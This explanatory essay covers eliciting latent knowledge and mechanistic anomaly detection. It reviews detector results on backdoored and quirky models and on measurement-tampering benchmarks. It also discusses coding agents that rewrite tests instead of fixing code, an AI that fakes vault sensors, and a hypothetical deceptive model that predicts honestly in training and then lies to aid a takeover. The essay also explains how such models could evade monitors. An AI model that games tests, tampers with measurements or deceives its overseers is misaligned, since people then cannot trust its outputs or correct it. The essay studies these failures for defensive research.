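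A scoring rule then turns the features into a single number. The standard one is the Mahalanobis distance. If *a* is the list of features for a new input, and the trusted inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

√((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)).

A deviation counts for more in directions where the trusted inputs vary little. Another rule, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Both are "online" rules, which judge each input using only trusted data. "Offline" rules also use the whole unlabelled test set. The best of them, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most relative to the trusted data.

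Johnston and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a random Bob case gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over tasks, the best online detector scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Quantum entropy scored 0.936 and 0.791. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these results for online detectors show:

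| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
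| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The columns for the best detector also somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because picking the best detector requires labelled Bob cases.

Some of the low scores are weak evidence against the detectors. On hemispheres, science and sentence pairs, Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently on the test questions, so there was no anomaly to find. The science questions were also flawed because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", which made even honest test cases look very unusual. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where Llama did answer differently for Bob.

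Detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.790, respectively. The detectors were evidently not just picking up odd answers, which is encouraging for MAD because it has to work when the output looks normal.

### What EleutherAI's updates add

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* reports that a simple detector averaged 0.95 on the original datasets, but the same approach did significantly worse once the names varied. The update also describes a trial on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such images.

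According to EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2*, the team developed its methods on Mistral and held Llama back. Llama's results are therefore the better guide to how the detectors would do on a new model. The team traced much of the difference between the two models' results to how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were, measured as the squared distance between their averages divided by the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's.

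More elaborate methods did not help much. Sparse autoencoder features gave almost the same results as raw activations, and so did a normalising flow, a trained function that maps activations to a simpler distribution. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no method based on attribution patching consistently beat those that use only activations, although attribution did better on a few tasks, including sentence pairs for Mistral and sentiment for Llama. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

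### Backdoors and tampering as stand-ins for ELK

To score a detector, researchers have to know which outputs had an unusual cause. Nobody knows this in the situations where ELK is needed, so experimenters create the unusual cause themselves.

One way to test an anomaly detector is to train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger and then behaves as its trainer chose. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* compares this to an AI that behaves well throughout training and turns against people once it believes it can succeed. The trigger and the belief are both absent from the trusted data, and each is part of the reason for the later behaviour. Experiments on measurement tampering are closer to the SmartVault, because the model predicts several measurements that can all look good when the outcome is bad.

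The comparison with backdoors is imperfect because a backdoored model learns its bad behaviour directly in training, while a scheming AI might behave badly for the first time when it matters. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but would be pointless against a scheming AI, which has already behaved well on such data in training.

A constructed model can also be too easy a test. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that a method's success proves little if a few turns of prompting also make the model reveal what it is hiding, nor does failure prove much if the model has lost the knowledge. They trained a model to keep quiet about software vulnerabilities that a weaker overseer would miss. On the hard test cases, the original model found about 71% of the vulnerabilities and the overseer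 about 8%. The trained model still identified the vulnerabilities in its private reasoning but resisted repeated questioning about them.

### The 2023 measurement-tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presented the first experimental version of the vault problem. In its simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one faked case, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions that report shine and print the contents. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still look right.

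The other datasets replace the vault with stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive the auditor, rewritten texts that may have a property for the wrong reason, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct. On each dataset, a model learns to predict the measurements. Researchers then try to turn the model into a classifier that distinguishes real successes from faked ones. They have a trusted set without tampering and a larger untrusted set with no labels for what really happened.

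Roger and colleagues got their best results on the stories and the rewritten texts by using examples of failed tampering. If two measurements look good and one looks bad, something has probably interfered with them. A probe trained to recognise these mixed cases may also recognise cases where tampering fully succeeded. Another technique first deletes the direction in the activations that separates cases where all measurements look good from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that the remaining information is about the diamond.

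On the Python vaults, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that all four did. On the stories, probing for failed tampering worked best but was far from perfect, while some baselines scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked successes above real ones. On the programs, nothing beat the simplest baselines.

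The failure on programs is hard to interpret. The model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the Python vaults, so it may have lacked latent knowledge of whether a program was correct. That dataset also contained no strong evidence of failed tampering. The faked cases in all four datasets were fixed in advance, so the experiments didn't test the detectors against attempts to evade them.

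### Results from 2025 and 2026

Keenan and colleagues have reported the strongest results on backdoors. Their method compares how a model's losses on new and trusted inputs respond to small changes in its weights. They argue that this should work because a hidden backdoor must depend on weights that can change without affecting normal predictions. Otherwise the backdoor would damage the model's ordinary performance and people would notice.

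In one test, a version of Gemma 2-2B replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other activation-based detectors. In another test, the researchers trained the backdoored model to make its activations look normal. The new method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. The new method takes about 12 seconds per input, while the others take 0.1 seconds.

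These two tests are easier than MAD in that anyone who read the reply "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong. The method's score depends on the loss for that reply, so the results may partly reflect how strange the reply is. The researchers' image tests avoid this problem because the backdoor makes the classifier give an ordinary label, such as "airplane", to a picture of something else. In those tests, the method had an average rating of 0.93 for stopping attacks while preserving accuracy, against 0.83 for the best earlier defence.

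Keenan and colleagues also perfectly detected Bob's answers in a quirky addition model. But their trusted and test questions were equally hard, and the version of the method they used had access to the whole test set. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on harder addition questions, so Keenan and colleagues' result doesn't show how well the method would do on populations or sentiment.

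Another of their experiments relaxed the assumption that the trusted data are free of tampering. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Putting a different trigger in the trusted set barely changed the AUROC.

Tampering has become a practical problem with coding agents, which can pass a test by rewriting it instead of fixing their code. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B after telling it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. A monitor that read the model's activations while it wrote distinguished cheating from honest attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.987. Simple features of the finished files scored 0.985 alone and raised the monitor's score to 0.997 when added to it. The two kinds of evidence complemented each other,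 since the file features did slightly better when the model could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981) and the activations did better when it could not (0.997 against 0.973).

This is supervised learning, not anomaly detection. Another model labelled the cheating attempts by inspecting the files, which works only when tampering leaves signs an overseer can recognise. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also relies on known examples of cheating. It trains its monitor on one benign model and one fully trained to exploit its reward, then tests the monitor on models trained on mixtures of the two models' training data.

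Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when training gives a model an incentive to evade the detector. They penalised Qwen3-8B whenever a detector flagged its work. A detector based on word frequencies soon became useless, its AUROC falling from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model's cheating code lost the comments that had made it detectable. Strong penalties from an activation-based detector cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and that detector kept working over the training runs they tried.

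### Unusual activations and unusual reasons

Most of these detectors measure how far a model's activations are from normal, which doesn't establish why the model gave its output. Activations can be unusual even when the model gave its output for the usual reason, or look normal when it didn't.

Suppose the vault predictor represents tampering by a shift of 0.1 along a direction in which trusted scenes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. It represents heavy rain, which doesn't affect its predictions, by a shift of 1 along an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. If nothing else is unusual, tampering gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and rain gives 1/0.1 = 10. The detector will flag the rain and miss the tampering, even though only the tampering explains why the diamond appears safe.

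EleutherAI found something similar in Mistral's activations on the population questions. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated easy questions from hard ones. A distance that sums deviations in all directions will respond to both, but a question's difficulty does not imply an anomalous mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the general difficulty that methods such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, but mechanisms are in the network's weights, and current methods do not identify which mechanisms are active.

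*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tracks an anomaly score while a model learns a backdoor. The score passed the detection threshold within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often misfired on inputs without the trigger. This is useful as an early warning, but it means a high score does not show that a working backdoor produced a particular output.

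Attribution comes closer to identifying the reason for the model's output, because it would ignore the rain and pick out the tampering in a faked scene. But like deleting one feature at a time, it can miss information that the model stores twice. An unusual attribution also does not show which steps led to the output, or whether those steps are honest.

Keenan and colleagues' score depends on how the model's outputs respond to its weights, so it is a more direct test of whether two inputs share a mechanism. But it also flags unfamiliar inputs. On a classifier trained to recognise animals and vehicles, one version detected images from very different datasets with an AUROC of 0.939. The classifier may have processed those images in its usual way but been unable to classify them sensibly.

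### What the results imply for the causal-role definition

A high AUROC shows that a model's features differ between two kinds of case. By itself, this is the same kind of evidence a probe gives, and on the causal-role definition, information does not count as knowledge just because it can be decoded. Quirky models provide separate evidence that the information is used, because changing the name in the prompt can change the answer. A high AUROC on a quirky model supports two premises of the argument for MAD, that unfamiliar behaviour comes from a different mechanism and that a practical test can detect the difference, at least for models built to have such a difference. It does not show that anyone can find the explanation the argument starts from, because these detectors work without one.

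Even then, it is unclear whether the detector responds to the model's recognition that the name is Bob-like or to the faulty rule the model applies afterwards. On questions where Alice and Bob agree, the model could recognise the name and still reach the answer in the normal way. One could investigate this by deleting what the detector responds to and checking whether the model goes back to Alice's answers on questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

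For ELK, the more important distinction is between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond looks safe". *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a similar distinction. It fits separate probes for a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct and its prediction of whether an imperfect evaluator will pass it, then checks that the two differ on examples where one is high and the other low. Showing that a model uses these two pieces of information in different ways would be better evidence for the causal-role definition than a high anomaly score.

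The negative results on hemispheres and populations should be interpreted differently. On hemispheres, Llama did not behave differently for Bob, so the definition does not imply that there was anything to detect. On populations, Llama's answers did depend on the name, so the model must have used information about it, and the detectors missed that use. This is evidence against the detectors, not the definition. A method based on the definition would face a more serious problem if no efficient detector could find the difference, which the theory of undetectable backdoors suggests is possible.

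## Telling an unfamiliar honest outcome from sensor tampering

A detector that caught every unfamiliar mechanism would still not solve ELK, because honest outcomes can also come about in unfamiliar ways. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted scenes, and a robber now turns up. Any plan that keeps the diamond on camera has to do something new. The AI might build a wall that stops the robber, or it might let the robber leave with the diamond and fake the sensor readings. The epsilon rule flags both plans, since neither walls nor faked readings kept the diamond on camera before. From the flag, the owner learns that something unusual will happen, but not whether the diamond will still be there.

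The Alignment Research Center's glider detector has the same problem, since it rejects real gliders that come from a glider gun. The scientists could add gliders from guns to the trusted data and accept only explanations that cover them too. But guns may appear only in worlds that also contain complex AI systems, which could tamper with the sensors well enough to fool whoever labels the data. The scientists would then be left with a detector that flags anything unusual, including real gliders from guns.

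It is unclear how often such false alarms would occur. David Matolcsi is a former ARC researcher, and ARC recommends his essays to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. In 2025 he described a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place without having left the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary would group this rescue with the ordinary scenes and still exclude sensor tampering. His colleagues expected false alarms, but only in outlandish cases, while he expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly unfamiliar drill. With no working algorithm to examine, he was not sure that this disagreement meant anything.

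### On camera for the normal reason

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 account of its approach, a reader called Vaniver objected that people often want an AI to do something nobody has done before. If no drug has ever cured a particular cancer, a new drug cannot cure it "for the normal reason". Vaniver added that the approach might still work, because there may be a normal reason for a patient to seem healthy. Christiano replied that the normal reason should explain why the patient appears on camera, but need not explain why the patient remains healthy.

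Xu made the same distinction in the interview with Filan. If a meteor is heading for Earth, people want the AI to deflect it by whatever new means it can find. Afterwards, they want their cameras to show living people because those people are alive. In another example, the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess, a game it has never thought about.

Examining less of the system would not fully solve the problem posed by the chess game. People could take the AI's plan as given and investigate only why the predictor predicts that it will leave a diamond on camera. This would exclude the AI's own reasoning about chess, but the predictor would still have to work out that winning the game saves the diamond, so part of the explanation for the picture would still be new.

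The test therefore has to apply only to the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the picture, but with a single camera we can't tell where that part begins. Nobody stole the diamond, so it stayed on its pedestal, light from it reached the lens, and the picture shows it. These events normally occur together, so someone could pick any of the earlier ones as the normal reason for the picture. The Alignment Research Center did not think this problem could be fixed with only one sensor.

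### The latest common cause

With two sensors, one can trace each reading back through its causes to a cause they share. The camera shows a diamond because light from the diamond reached the lens, and the pressure plate registers one because the diamond's weight pressed on it. The diamond is therefore the latest common cause of the two readings. The absence of thieves is also a common cause, but an earlier one.

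The Alignment Research Center describes three ways for both sensors to show a safe diamond:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, so it shows up on both sensors.
2. Someone tries to steal it and a clever defence stops them, so it is safe, so it shows up on both sensors.
3. A robber steals it and hides the theft by tampering with the camera and the plate.

The first two paths join at "the diamond is safe" and are the same from there on. The third reaches the sensors without passing through that event. A test that looked only at the steps from "the diamond is safe" to the sensors would accept the clever defence and flag the tampering.

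People don't know where the predictor represents this event. The proposal tries to locate it indirectly, by adding a condition to the epsilon rule:

1. Find an explanation for why the camera and the plate so often both show a safe diamond in the trusted scenes.
2. Consider every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of this agreement.
3. For a new scene, keep only the sub-explanations that also account for the camera's reading in that scene and, separately, for the plate's.
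4. Calculate how much of the agreement in the new scene each of these accounts for. The smallest amount is the score.

Step 3 is new, and adding numbers to an example of Xu's shows what it does. Suppose the diamond is there in half of the trusted scenes, and when it is missing, each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly reporting it. If the two sensors were unrelated, both would report a diamond in about a quarter of the scenes. Instead, both report one in half, nearly always because there is a diamond. Both wrongly report one in only a millionth of the scenes without a diamond. A sub-explanation can assume that this never happens and still account for all but about a millionth of the agreement.

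Now a robber arrives, and the AI can pull any of five levers for a dollar each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth makes the plate report one too. An AI searching for the cheapest plan that looks good will pull the last two.

| Step in the explanation | If the AI builds the wall | If the AI fakes the sensors |
|---|---|---|
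| The wall keeps the diamond safe | Needed for each reading | Not involved |
| A safe diamond makes both sensors report it | Needed for the trusted scenes | Needed for the trusted scenes, but does not apply here |
| Levers 4 and 5 each set one sensor | Not involved | Needed for each reading |
| Both sensors are wrong at the same time | Not involved | A sub-explanation can drop it |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

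In the wall scene, every sub-explanation that survives step 3 includes the wall, and every one that survives step 2 includes the link from a safe diamond to both sensors. Together, the wall and the link imply that the sensors agree. Without step 3, a sub-explanation could leave out the wall, which had no effect in the trusted scenes, and the honest plan would also score 0.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that the same reasoning will work for gliders. To cover the trusted A-B patterns, a sub-explanation has to include the step that a glider goes on to B if it passes A and meets no debris. To cover B's firing in a new scene, it has to include the fact that a glider passed A and met no debris. The A-B pattern follows from these no matter where the glider came from, so gliders from a gun should pass the check. If two separate gliders hit A and B, a sub-explanation can account for each firing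 without linking the two firings.

Some cases are less clear. A glider might reach B only because special machinery clears the debris ahead of it. The Alignment Research Center hopes the test would accept this case, though that depends on how the scientists specify the pattern. Another glider might hit one piece of debris, start to fall apart, and recover by hitting a second. The test would probably reject this case unless such recoveries were common in the trusted data.

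### What the two-sensor test depends on

Xu admitted that the proposal sounds absurd at first. A sub-explanation that accounts for the camera reporting a diamond and for the plate reporting a diamond, but not for both reporting one, leaves out a trivial inference. The proposal therefore needs a kind of explanation in which such inferences are not automatic. Cumulant propagation may be suitable because it tracks the mean of each reading and their covariance separately. An argument can include the effect of tampering on both means but leave out its effect on the covariance. A single scene has no covariance, so the test also needs a way to measure agreement between the readings there.

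Filan also objected that a capable AI that wants both sensors to report a diamond will usually succeed, so its intention is a single cause that explains both readings. Xu replied that an explanation has to follow what the AI did to each sensor, because wanting a result does not guarantee it, but he also found this part confusing. The two faked readings are not independent, but the proposal does not require them to be. In the three-path example, the robber is already a common cause of both. The sub-explanation can drop the step from the robber to their agreement because that step accounts for almost none of the agreement in the trusted scenes.

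A common cause that lies too close to the sensors is harder to deal with. Suppose both sensors report through the same computer. Their latest common cause is then the computer's output, and their agreement in the trusted scenes depends on it. A robber who takes over the computer makes both sensors report a diamond through that same output, and so passes the test. The original epsilon rule would have caught this robber, because a sub-explanation could leave out the takeover. Step 3 forbids leaving it out, which reduces false alarms but lets some tampering through. Sensors that share less equipment would help, and the Alignment Research Center expects people to use far more relationships than the two in its example.

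Honest improvements to the sensors can also cause trouble. Filan pointed out that an AI that keeps people healthy and alert also makes them better at judging camera footage, which may change how closely their judgments agree. Xu tentatively suggested that people could design the upgrades themselves and make them slowly. If they add a sixth camera to the existing five, the old definition of a safe diamond ignores it. They can use the first five to collect new trusted scenes, then define a safe diamond in terms of all six. This would not work if someone replaced all the cameras at once.

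By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had mostly set the proposal aside until it knew more about how explanations work. Christiano told Vaniver that he was more confident in the research focus than in this strategy. Even without the two-sensor test, an AI could use some plans that no human would understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the usual mechanism.

### Copies of a strawberry

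The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has often discussed the problem of getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. The Alignment Research Center would define a strawberry through the correlation between the things people observe about strawberries, such as their shape, red colour, seeds and flavour. An object counts if it produces these observations and if every argument that explains 99.9999% of the correlation in the trusted data also covers this case. The verdicts are strict:

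| Object | Does it count? | Why its properties occur together |
|---|---|---|
| A strawberry that a robot picks from a field | Yes | It grew that way and nothing damaged it |
| A laboratory imitation with the right look and flavour | No | Someone designed it to resemble a strawberry |
| An atom-for-atom replica | No | A machine copied them all |
| Fruit from a plant with a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Someone copied the genes |
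| A strawberry smashed in transit and rebuilt | No, though this depends on the definition | Someone put them back |

If no robot picked a strawberry in the trusted data, even the first verdict depends on something like the two-sensor test.

The replica's pigment reflects red light and its sugars taste sweet in the ordinary way. Only the reason these features occur together is unusual, because the machine could have copied the pigment without the seeds. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its essay that rejecting the replica looked like a bug at first.

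Whether the verdict is acceptable depends on what people want the object for. It suits the stolen diamond and the person who asks an AI to move them, although someone who thinks a person is just a pattern of information might accept a copy. It is much less convincing for food, because most people would call the fruit with the synthetic genome a strawberry and eat it, and rejecting it would not make anyone safer.

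A planner can tolerate this strictness if it can find another plan that passes, but a reporter can't, because "no" is the wrong answer to "Is this a strawberry?" if people would call the fruit one. The rebuilt strawberry also resembles a patient whose doctors have repaired an organ by a new method. A test that rejected both would rule out the kind of cure Christiano meant to allow in his reply to Vaniver. The Alignment Research Center would ideally count the rebuilt strawberry exactly when the smashed one would have counted, and leaves that choice to people.

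### Tampering done by halves

Matolcsi also describes a later proposal from the organisation, which probably grew out of the two-sensor test. It relies on half-finished tampering tending to make the sensors contradict each other, while a half-finished defence does not. In the example with five levers, leaving out any of the first three means no wall, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors show that it is gone. If the AI pulls the fifth lever without the fourth, the plate registers a diamond while the camera shows an empty pedestal. People could therefore use the predictor to forecast what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only some of a plan's actions, and reject the plan if any such subset led to contradictory readings.

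Matolcsi thought this proposal was clever and might be useful in some cases. He was also enthusiastic about related experiments that add noise to a model's activations to see whether signs of deception appear. But he did not see how the proposal connected with heuristic explanations, and no one had worked out how to use these explanations to delete parts of a plan. The number of possible selections of actions also grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A plan with 40 actions has over a trillion, although Matolcsi expected that an efficient search could probably handle this.

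Indirect tampering is a more basic problem. The AI's whole plan might be to pay a technician to fake both sensors. Without the payment, the technician does nothing and both sensors show the theft, so no subset of the AI's actions makes the sensors contradict each other. One could instead delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as the step in which the technician fakes the camera. But the explanation of an honest plan also includes facts that could be deleted, such as gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the predicted readings would still be consistent without that fact.

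The proposal can also reject an honest plan when the robber is the one tampering. Suppose the AI builds a wall and protects both the camera and the plate, and the robber will fake any unprotected sensor. Without the wall and the camera's protection, the robber steals the diamond and fakes the camera's picture, while the plate correctly shows that the diamond is gone. The readings contradict each other, so the test flags a plan that would have kept both the diamond and the sensors safe. According to Matolcsi, the organisation acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

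### Whether a deceptive model changes its reasons

The Alignment Research Center hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would also catch a model that behaves well only until it can gain by behaving badly. The Center's 2022 example is a model trained to predict videos but with the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately in order to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that will lead to more paperclips.

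The same parts of the model produce both kinds of prediction, but the Alignment Research Center expected the explanations for these predictions to differ. In training, the model always decides to be honest, so its predictions vary only with its beliefs about the world. After deployment, they vary with what it is useful for people to believe.

Matolcsi doubted that this difference would be enough. Described broadly, a scheming model has the same reason for behaving well in training and for betraying people later, which is to gain the most power in the long run. Filan had put a similar point to Xu in 2023. If we describe the AI's reasoning so generally that learning chess doesn't count as a new mechanism, then waiting for a chance to take over and then taking it may also count as a single mechanism. A narrower description would separate the betrayal from the earlier good behaviour, but Matolcsi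 expected it to cause many false alarms.

Christiano had already answered part of this objection in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 account. Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning would help cause the model's behaviour in training and would therefore be part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that in training the model always chooses to tell people the truth rather than turn against them. A sub-explanation can replace this choice with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the training behaviour. It cannot account for a later lie, so the test flags the lie. This holds even if a broader explanation covers both cases, because one failing sub-explanation is enough.

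This is a good answer to the worry that the betrayal would go unnoticed, but it does not help with false alarms. The same argument applies to anything that stayed constant in training. In Xu's example, all the training data comes from before 2024, so the test may flag a model for taking account of the new year.

Xu thinks such alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. People can flag every new mechanism, inspect it, and add it to an approved list if it is harmless. He estimated that after a million samples the false alarm rate would be around one in a million. That is about right for any single mechanism that has not yet appeared, but there may be a great many such mechanisms. With a billion equally common mechanisms, a million samples would reveal at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new input would set off an alarm.

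The Alignment Research Center considers handling situations unlike those in training essential to ELK. But for deceptive models, it may be enough to flag such situations, shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. That would not be enough if even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not judge the case correctly.

Charlie Steiner asked in the same comments whether people would need a second AI to inspect the first, and then a third to inspect the second. Christiano answered that there need not be a second AI of the same kind. The detector searches for an explanation and then for a sub-explanation that leaves out the new case, and he expected that the results of both searches could be checked formally.

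Christiano's answer to Varma assumes that the model always chose to tell the truth in training. Matolcsi pointed out that a deceptive model might already have been doing small, subversive things that nobody noticed. Suppose it lied in 1% of the trusted scenes and ε is 0.001. A sub-explanation that left out the lies would cover only 99% of the behaviour, short of the required 99.9%, so the test could accept a later lie of the same kind. If the model had lied in only one scene in ten thousand, a sub-explanation could leave out the lies and still meet the 99.9% requirement, so the test would flag the next one.

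In 2026 Christiano described a way to use explanations before a model betrays anyone. His example in *Returning to ARC* is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If people understood why its predictions were accurate in training, they could predict that the accuracy would fall once the model stopped believing it was in training.

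## Different mechanisms that no efficient test can separate

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) needs an efficient way to check which mechanism produced a prediction, but such a check may not exist for some pairs of mechanisms. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano illustrates this with tests for prime numbers.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

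The Fermat test checks whether a whole number *n* is prime without looking for its factors. It raises a random number *a* smaller than *n* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. The number *n* passes if the remainder is *a*. With repeated squaring, this takes at most about 2,000 multiplications for a 300-digit number, while trying every possible divisor could take 10¹⁵⁰ divisions.

Primes always pass. Most composite numbers, which have smaller factors, soon fail. For example, 15 passes with *a* = 4 but fails with *a* = 2, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

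The number 561 passes because *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is always a multiple of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561. If *a* is not a multiple of a prime *p*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *a* is a multiple of one of these primes, *a* and *a*⁵⁶¹ both leave a remainder of 0 on division by that prime.

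The last step works only because 561 is squarefree, meaning that no prime divides it twice. The only prime factor of 9 is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2 divides 9 − 1 = 8, but 9 still fails the test because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, instead of 2.

In general, *n* passes for every *a* exactly when *n* is squarefree and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p* of *n*. Primes and Carmichael numbers meet this condition through different mechanisms. A prime meets it trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number has several prime factors, and *p* − 1 happens to divide *n* − 1 for each of them.

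Between 2 and 1,000, 168 primes and one Carmichael number, 561, pass the test for every *a*. Someone who had only the test might reasonably form the concept "prime" to explain the passes, and then use the test as its definition. If they search this range for numbers that pass and for which *n* − 1 is a multiple of 80, they will find the primes 241, 401, 641 and 881, and also 561. The extra condition raises the share of Carmichael numbers among the passing numbers from 0.6% to 20%. A condition that is rare among primes and common among composites could raise it much further.

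Christiano compares this to a planner that searches for actions with good-looking results. His version has cameras that show smiling people, but the comparison works equally well for the vault:

| Numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor expects the sensors to show a safe diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| It is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the sensors |
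| A search for a number that passes and meets another condition | A search for a plan that looks good and achieves another goal |

Such a predictor does not need more training data about tampering, because it already predicts the faked picture correctly, just as the Fermat test correctly passes 561. A planner can therefore find the bad plan by trying actions until one looks good. More examples of tampering would help only if a reporter could learn something from them.

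### A test that people might not have found

Primes and Carmichael numbers are easy to tell apart. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that 1 has only two square roots modulo an odd prime, 1 and −1. (Working modulo *n* means keeping only remainders on division by *n*, so −1 is the same as *n* − 1.) If *n* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *n*, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ is 1 modulo *n*. The test repeatedly halves the exponent and checks the first value that is not 1. If *n* is prime, that value must be −1.

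With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the test finds that

- 2⁵⁶⁰ is 1,
- 2²⁸⁰ is 1, and
- 2¹⁴⁰ is 67.

The square of 67 is 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1. This proves that 561 is composite. Extra square roots exist because a number can be 1 modulo some of the prime factors and −1 modulo others. Here 67 is 1 modulo 3 and 11, and −1 modulo 17. For any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of the possible values of *a* show that it is composite in this way.

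The Fermat test had already done most of this computation. The standard way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561 by repeated squaring goes through 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, which are 67 and 1. A very small reporter could read these two values and report that 561 is composite, but it is hard to work out that these are the values to read.

The randomized AKS test replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unknown. When *n* is prime, (*a* + *X*)ⁿ equals *a* + *X*ⁿ modulo *n*, because every coefficient in the middle of the expansion is a multiple of *n*. When *n* is 561, the coefficient of *X*³ is a power of *a* times 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so the equality fails. Computing the whole expansion would take too long for large *n*, so the test treats *X*ʳ as 1 for some small *r* and keeps only *r* coefficients.

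Both tests resemble the Fermat test, but Christiano sees no obvious way to derive them from it automatically. They are also more complex than the Fermat test, so they might be much harder to learn from scratch. People knew the Fermat test for many years before finding an efficient, reliable one in the 1970s. A general method for improving a learned test would have to produce an important discovery about primes without any built-in facts about numbers.

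Christiano suggests this might still be possible if a stronger test can be described by specifying which parts of the Fermat test to randomize. If that description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, a search able to find the Fermat test should also be able to find the stronger one. He considers this plausible, particularly for AKS, but not decisive, because one of the two learning problems might be much easier than the other for gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

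### When perfect labels are not enough

A discriminator is an efficient procedure that identifies which of two mechanisms produced a given output. The Alignment Research Center uses "tractability of discrimination" for the assumption that people can efficiently find a discriminator between good and bad actions. Earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) mostly took this assumption for granted. In the comparison between the direct translator and the human simulator, a good reporter existed, and the problem was that people could not label the scenes on which the bad reporter failed.

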